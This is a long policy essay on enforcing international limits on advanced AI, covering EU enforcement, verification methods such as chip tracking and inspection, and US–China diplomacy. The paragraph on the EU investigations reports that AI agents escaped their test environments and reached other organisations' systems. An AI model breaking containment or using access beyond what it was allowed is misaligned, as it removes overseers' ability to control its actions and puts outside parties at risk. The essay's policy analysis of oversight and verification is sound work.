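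Three weeks later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. They suggested measuring ability by how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan offered to work with them, but objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Anthropic, December 2026) that companies could easily game this measure and that it misses much of what makes a model capable. If Kaplan is right, a company could build a much more powerful system without breaking the agreement, just as a government can call any weapon responsible.

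### The first test of the EU's power to fine

Some promises are becoming legal duties. Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish safety policies and follow them, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The EU's AI Act goes further, with rules on transparency and reducing risk. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their yearly sales.

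Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission had begun asking about incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, in which AI agents left their test environments during the summer and reached other organisations' systems. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission is now preparing formal investigations, which could begin in December 2026 or slip to January. Officially, the Commission has only requested information and is still studying the replies.

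The companies may have a good defence, because the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks, but lawyers dispute whether the Act applies that broadly (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). Both companies also disclosed the incidents themselves. If the Commission punishes them and ignores companies that disclose less, it could encourage others to keep quiet.

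Even the maximum fine might be too small to deter a company that expects to escape it. If a new model would raise a company's sales by 10 per cent, and skipping some safety work would let the company release it a month early, the extra month would bring in about 0.8 per cent of a year's sales. A company that sees a 10 per cent chance of the maximum fine expects to lose only 0.3 per cent of a year's sales. It would have a financial reason to wait only if it put that chance above about 28 per cent. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market, which could cost a company much more than the fine but would also hurt Europeans who relied on the model.

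### Whether governments are starting to protect AI companies

Governments can punish a company much more easily than they can punish a powerful state. A company has no veto or army, and its own government can search its offices, freeze its accounts or prosecute its managers. In the sceptics' model, the chance that someone acts could therefore be very high, but it depends on whether the government wants to act, and why.

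The United States moved quickly in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored 19 days later. By comparison, governments took eight months just to blame Russia for NotPetya. But the action appears to have been meant to control the release of powerful models, not to punish a broken safety promise. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice, although the president's June order on AI models had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

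An earlier dispute is more worrying for anyone who relies on company promises. In February 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged the decision in court. The American government punished Anthropic for keeping its restrictions, and is not known to have responded as harshly to any of the broken or abandoned promises in the table.

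American AI companies may get more protection against foreign governments. Trump threatened a trade investigation in September 2025 after the EU fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising business. That December, his administration barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner, from entering the United States because of European rules for online platforms. Neither dispute was about AI safety, and the threat came too late to stop the fine. But a company with such backing has some of the advantages that a state gets from a powerful protector, as Syria did from Russia.

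There is no public evidence that American pressure has delayed the EU's investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, and the legal doubts could explain the Commission's caution. Washington's treatment of Anthropic also suggests that governments don't reliably protect the companies that are important to them. Washington may defend a company against foreign regulators because it wants to keep control of the technology for itself.

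## Whether an AI agreement would be easier or harder to enforce than earlier ones

Governments have more power over AI companies than over each other, so rules that bind the United States and China would be the hardest to enforce. Agreements on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons are only a partial guide to how well such rules would work. The entries in the table below are rough judgements, and the AI column could change within a few years.

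| | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from cheating | Small for a well-armed state | Small for a state with nuclear weapons | Large, especially for a state without a nuclear protector | Large profits, and possibly a decisive military lead |
| Visibility | Attacks leave victims and samples, but stocks can stay hidden | Very low | High for the plants that make bomb material | High for big data centres, low for what their chips are doing |
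| Capable parties | Most industrial countries | Dozens of countries | Nine have them, and more could build them | A few companies can train the best models, but far more people could run them |
| Supply chokepoints | Weak, because many ingredients have civilian uses | Almost none | Strong: plutonium and highly enriched uranium | Very strong for now: advanced chips and the machines that make them |
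| Time to respond | Usually years, since stocks alone rarely shift the balance | Years, if anyone notices | Usually years | Perhaps months |
| Reversibility | Inspectors can watch a state destroy its stocks | A state can destroy its stocks but soon grow more | A state can dismantle its bombs and account for most of the material | Nobody can yet prove that every copy of a model is gone |

Big data centres need so much electricity and cooling that they are hard to hide, much like enrichment plants. But they have many lawful uses, as a vaccine laboratory does, so an inspector who finds one still has to work out what its chips are doing.

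An AI agreement compares worst with earlier ones on how much states would gain by cheating, because a state that gave up training more powerful AI would lose commercial income as well as a possible military advantage.

AI models are also much easier to use than to create. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) says that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. Every extra nuclear bomb needs more plutonium or uranium, while copying a model costs almost nothing. An agreement therefore has to stop states from training a dangerous model. If a state trained one anyway, inspectors would have to monitor even small groups of chips that could run it.

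### How inspectors could find and check large training runs

The most detailed study of how to verify an AI agreement is *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that draws on earlier research and 18 expert interviews. It covers projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. Inspectors would check that a country's declared computing is what the country claims it is, and would look for computing it has not declared.

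Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to do this. The table combines them with two ways of locating chips, taken from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024).

| Method | What it could reveal | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Whether declared chips stay where they should | Could start now if governments gave access |
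| Chips report their own location | Roughly where each chip is | Needs more secure chips |
| Security features inside chips record their work | What programs the chips ran | Some features are in use, but not secure enough for this |
| Devices record data passing between chips | Whether the work matches the declaration | Needs development; could be added to existing chips |
| Power meters and other sensors | Whether declared work accounts for all the chips' activity | Needs development |
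| Whistleblower programmes | Secret projects and false declarations | Could start soon |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies in a country's account | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Any of the above | In use |

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on a search for secret data centres. Few factories make advanced chips, so inspectors could record each one as it left and then check that it stayed in a declared location. Chips already sold would be harder to track.

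Inspectors who know where a chip is would still have to check what it is used for. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 H100 chips, which can do 7.2 million chip-hours of work in 30 days. A training run of 10²⁴ operations, the limit in MIRI's draft agreement, takes about 280,000 chip-hours at full speed, or just under 4 per cent of that total. To rule out a prohibited run, inspectors would have to account for about 96 per cent of the chip-hours. If the limit were ten times as high, they would have to account for only about 61 per cent. The strict limit that MIRI wants for safety would therefore make inspection considerably harder.

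One way to confirm declared work is to repeat a sample of it on computers that both countries trust. Those computers would be difficult to build, because American and Chinese officials would each suspect the other country's equipment of containing hidden weaknesses. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a series on security devices for AI chips, suggest that each side could supply its own checking processor. The device would lock if the two processors produced different results. Testers could also take finished devices apart at random. If someone had tampered with 1,000 devices and testers examined one in every thousand, they would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one.

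Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that most of the verification methods they studied needed years of research before they could be used. In 2026, Barnett found that tools for monitoring chips still had to advance beyond prototypes and demonstrations. An agreement signed soon would therefore depend mostly on inspectors, informants and spies. Informants can expose a secret programme in time, as one did with Taiwan's nuclear work, which the United States then stopped. But about sixteen years passed before a defector described Biopreparat, which employed tens of thousands of people. Barnett thinks a government would struggle to recruit top AI researchers into a secret programme unnoticed, because so few people can advance the field. However, a small programme would also have fewer people who might reveal it.

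Several imperfect detection methods can work well together. If six methods each had a 40 per cent chance of exposing a secret project in time, and the chances were independent, the project would have less than a 5 per cent chance of escaping all six. In practice the chances are not fully independent, since whistleblower programmes and interviews both depend on staff being willing to talk.

A government might also sign in good faith and then fail to control its own companies. During China's 2013–2017 campaign against air pollution, some local governments under-reported emissions to protect their industries until the central government sent its own inspectors. Local officials who saw an AI company as a source of growth would have similar motives.

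Even perfect verification would show only that countries were following the technical rule. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that someone must separately work out whether that rule, such as a limit on training, prevents the harm it targets. They also warn that badly designed monitoring could expose trade secrets or give whoever runs it too much power.

### How governments could lose the ability to restrain AI

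While researchers work on verification, other changes may be making an agreement harder to enforce. Barnett, who works at MIRI, examines 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI even if they all wanted to. He considers five of them almost impossible to reverse, six difficult and four reversible. Two of the sceptics' main concerns, weak enforcement and states refusing inspections, are among the reversible ones. A new president can decide to admit inspectors, for example. The discovery of a more efficient way to train a model is harder to reverse because researchers can't be made to forget it.

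The spread of chips is one of the difficulties in enforcing an AI agreement. Most of the world's AI computing power is still in a fairly small number of large data centres, but the number of chips in smaller countries is growing quickly, and smuggled chips leave few records. Governments that expect a ban might also stockpile chips before it takes effect. The prospect of a ban on anti-satellite weapons similarly gave India a reason to test one first.

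Barnett considers improvements in training methods almost impossible to reverse. By various estimates, they reduce the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year. Suppose that training some dangerous model would take 100,000 chips today. The same job would need fewer than 16 chips, the number that MIRI's draft would let people keep without monitoring, in about eight years at the slow rate or a little over two at the fast rate. Governments therefore have little idea how soon someone could train such a model on unmonitored chips.

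Governments could slow this down by restricting research, as MIRI's draft proposes, and by interviewing researchers about their work. These measures would help much less once AI systems could do the research themselves. Barnett therefore wants governments to act before any company automates AI research, which several are racing to do.

Proving that an AI model has been deleted has no real equivalent in older arms control. Inspectors could at least watch ships carry away Syria's declared chemicals, although Assad kept some bombs. The largest models that anyone can download take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and developers make many copies during ordinary training. Even an honest government could not prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. A state caught with a forbidden model therefore could not restore trust by giving it up, which weakens an important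 option in negotiations.

Barnett is more optimistic about enforcement. He accepts that leaders might be unwilling to threaten force, which would leave an agreement without enough deterrence. But he expects that leaders frightened enough to restrain their own AI would also be frightened enough to punish others. This argument is convincing if the country that cheats is weak, but less so if it has nuclear weapons.

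He admits that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or which model would be the first governments could not contain. He concludes that governments should act early and cautiously. Someone who thinks catastrophe unlikely could still agree, as long as keeping the option open requires little sacrifice. But his plan would let people keep using today's models because he considers them safe enough. If one of them turned out to be more dangerous than he thinks, governments would have to monitor far more chips than he proposes.

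### When a decisive lead ends later punishment

In the earlier example of repeated dealings, a state could gain 100 by cheating but would lose cooperation worth 190, so it complied. Now suppose that a successful AI project would put the state beyond punishment, and that its leader sees a 60 per cent chance of success. The expected loss falls to 40 per cent of 190, or 76. The state now expects a net gain of 24, so it cheats. Any chance of success above about 47 per cent would make cheating worthwhile, even if success brought no other benefit.

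The result can change again if the leader thinks the project might destroy the state along with everyone else. Suppose the state would lose 1,000 in that case, and its leader puts the chance at 5 per cent. Cheating then brings a 95 per cent chance of the average gain of 24 and a 5 per cent chance of that loss. The expected loss is about 27, so the state keeps the agreement. If the leader puts the chance at 1 per cent, the state expects to gain about 14 and cheats. The break-even point is about 2.3 per cent, so two leaders whose estimates differ by only a few percentage points could make opposite decisions.

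Even a frightened leader will hold back only if rivals seem to be complying too, and verification would have to provide that reassurance.

Aarne and Petrie use a simpler model of two rival powers. They value continued cooperation at 1, and both losing the race and a catastrophe at 0. If one side cheats, the other eventually finds out and starts racing too. Cheating pays if

value of winning × (1 − risk of catastrophe) × cheat's chance of winning > 1

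The table gives the chance of winning above which cheating pays.

| Value of winning | 1% risk of catastrophe | 10% risk | One-in-three risk | 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 67% | 74% | Never pays | Never pays |
| 2 | 51% | 56% | 75% | Never pays |
| 5 | 20% | 22% | 30% | 40% |

Aarne and Petrie consider it reasonable to assume that victory is worth 1.5 times as much as continued cooperation and that the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent. They base the risk partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, in which the median respondent saw at least a 5 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Under these assumptions, cheating would be worthwhile only with at least a 74 per cent chance of winning. If inspectors detected cheating quickly, the other side could start racing almost at once and the cheat's chance would be close to 50 per cent, so the agreement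 would hold. But if a leader thought victory was worth five times as much as continued cooperation, even very fast detection would not deter cheating.

The model probably makes agreements look somewhat too stable because it treats losing to a rival as no better than extinction. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that most leaders would rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI, and this preference makes racing more tempting.

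By the same reasoning, a country that is far ahead has less reason to sign an agreement limiting AI, because it may already have a good chance of winning. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the country behind could offer it concessions. The United States is currently ahead of China, so it would have to see a high danger in winning, or be offered generous concessions, before it signed.

### What Washington and Beijing believe about the danger

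These calculations depend more on what leaders believe about the danger than on whether they respect international law. The evidence about the American president's beliefs is fairly discouraging for supporters of an agreement. In September 2026 Trump dismissed warnings that AI could wipe out humanity as a "hoax", according to Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026), which also describes a split in his administration over whether to rein in the technology. *Battle over AI escalates and Trump attacks those demanding restrictions* (Edelson, 2026) reports that he also attacked executives who were calling for regulation. If he means what he says, the table's 1 per cent column is the highest that could describe his view.

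Later that month Trump nevertheless agreed with Xi Jinping to start a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for warning each other of incidents, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported. The White House called it a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, while the Chinese government called it an AI dialogue, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Trump's administration uses "Super Intelligence" for AI in general, so the name is not evidence that Washington fears superintelligence.

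Trump's treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has taken the risks more seriously in public. In November he said the two countries expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. But *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also notes that Trump had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Two days before the leaders met again in Shenzhen, neither government had explained who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

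At the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence with great interest, but not how to define it. He rejected global AI regulation the same day, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to address AI's security risks and keep AI under human control.

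Xi sounds more worried than Trump, but he gives up little by saying so. China is behind, so it would benefit from any rule that slowed the United States more than it slowed China. Trump's dismissals may be partly aimed at American voters. A concession from either government would be much better evidence of fear, but neither has publicly accepted a limit on how powerful a model its own companies may train.

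In the one specific commitment, Bessent said, the presidents agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He added that American companies still had to keep their lead because that was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. That same week, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in other countries.

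Official beliefs can change quickly. Baker and colleagues cite the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of September 11, 2001, as shocks that led even rivals to cooperate, and suggest that a serious AI incident could do the same. But a shock might come only after chips and dangerous models had spread too far to control, the situation Barnett fears.

### What each position would have governments do now

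Sceptics of treaties would rather the United States protect its lead than negotiate limits. It would restrict chip exports, stop rivals from stealing its models and regulate its own companies. Scher and Thiergart accept that this strategy, if it worked, could make an international agreement unnecessary, at least in the short term. It also doesn't require China's cooperation. But it would leave the US government as the main check on American companies, and a president who considers the danger a hoax has little reason to restrain them.

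People who put more faith in norms would start with narrow rules about acts that are easy to recognise. The understanding on military decisions is a reasonable candidate. An officer would probably notice if a computer launched an attack without anyone's approval. However, the words "major" and "involved" are very open to interpretation, and neither country can check the other's compliance. Early norms could also help with verification. Whistleblower programmes and interviews are among the few methods that could start soon, and they work best if some people on a secret project think it is wrong.

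Barnett would have governments build the means of control now and decide later whether to use them. He wants them to require new AI chips to report their location, encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips, and keep chip manufacturing concentrated. The United States and China would also tell each other where their major data centres are. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) proposes a similar "pause button", consisting of 11 measures for restricting and tracking computing power. Building the controls first is the most practical of the three approaches while Trump and Xi describe the danger of AI so differently, because governments would not yet have to agree on how dangerous it is.

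Its main weakness is that the United States already uses its control over chips against China. Bessent said that China had ordered few of the chips Washington still lets it buy while it tries to build its own supply chain, though he thinks it is probably many years behind. New restrictions give China more reason to catch up, and once it could make its own advanced chips, the threat of cutting off supplies would no longer make it comply with an agreement. Baker and colleagues suggest that if American officials could verify how foreign buyers used the chips, they could allow more sales instead of banning exports to whole countries. China would then have a commercial reason to accept monitoring, even if its leaders never came to fear superintelligence.
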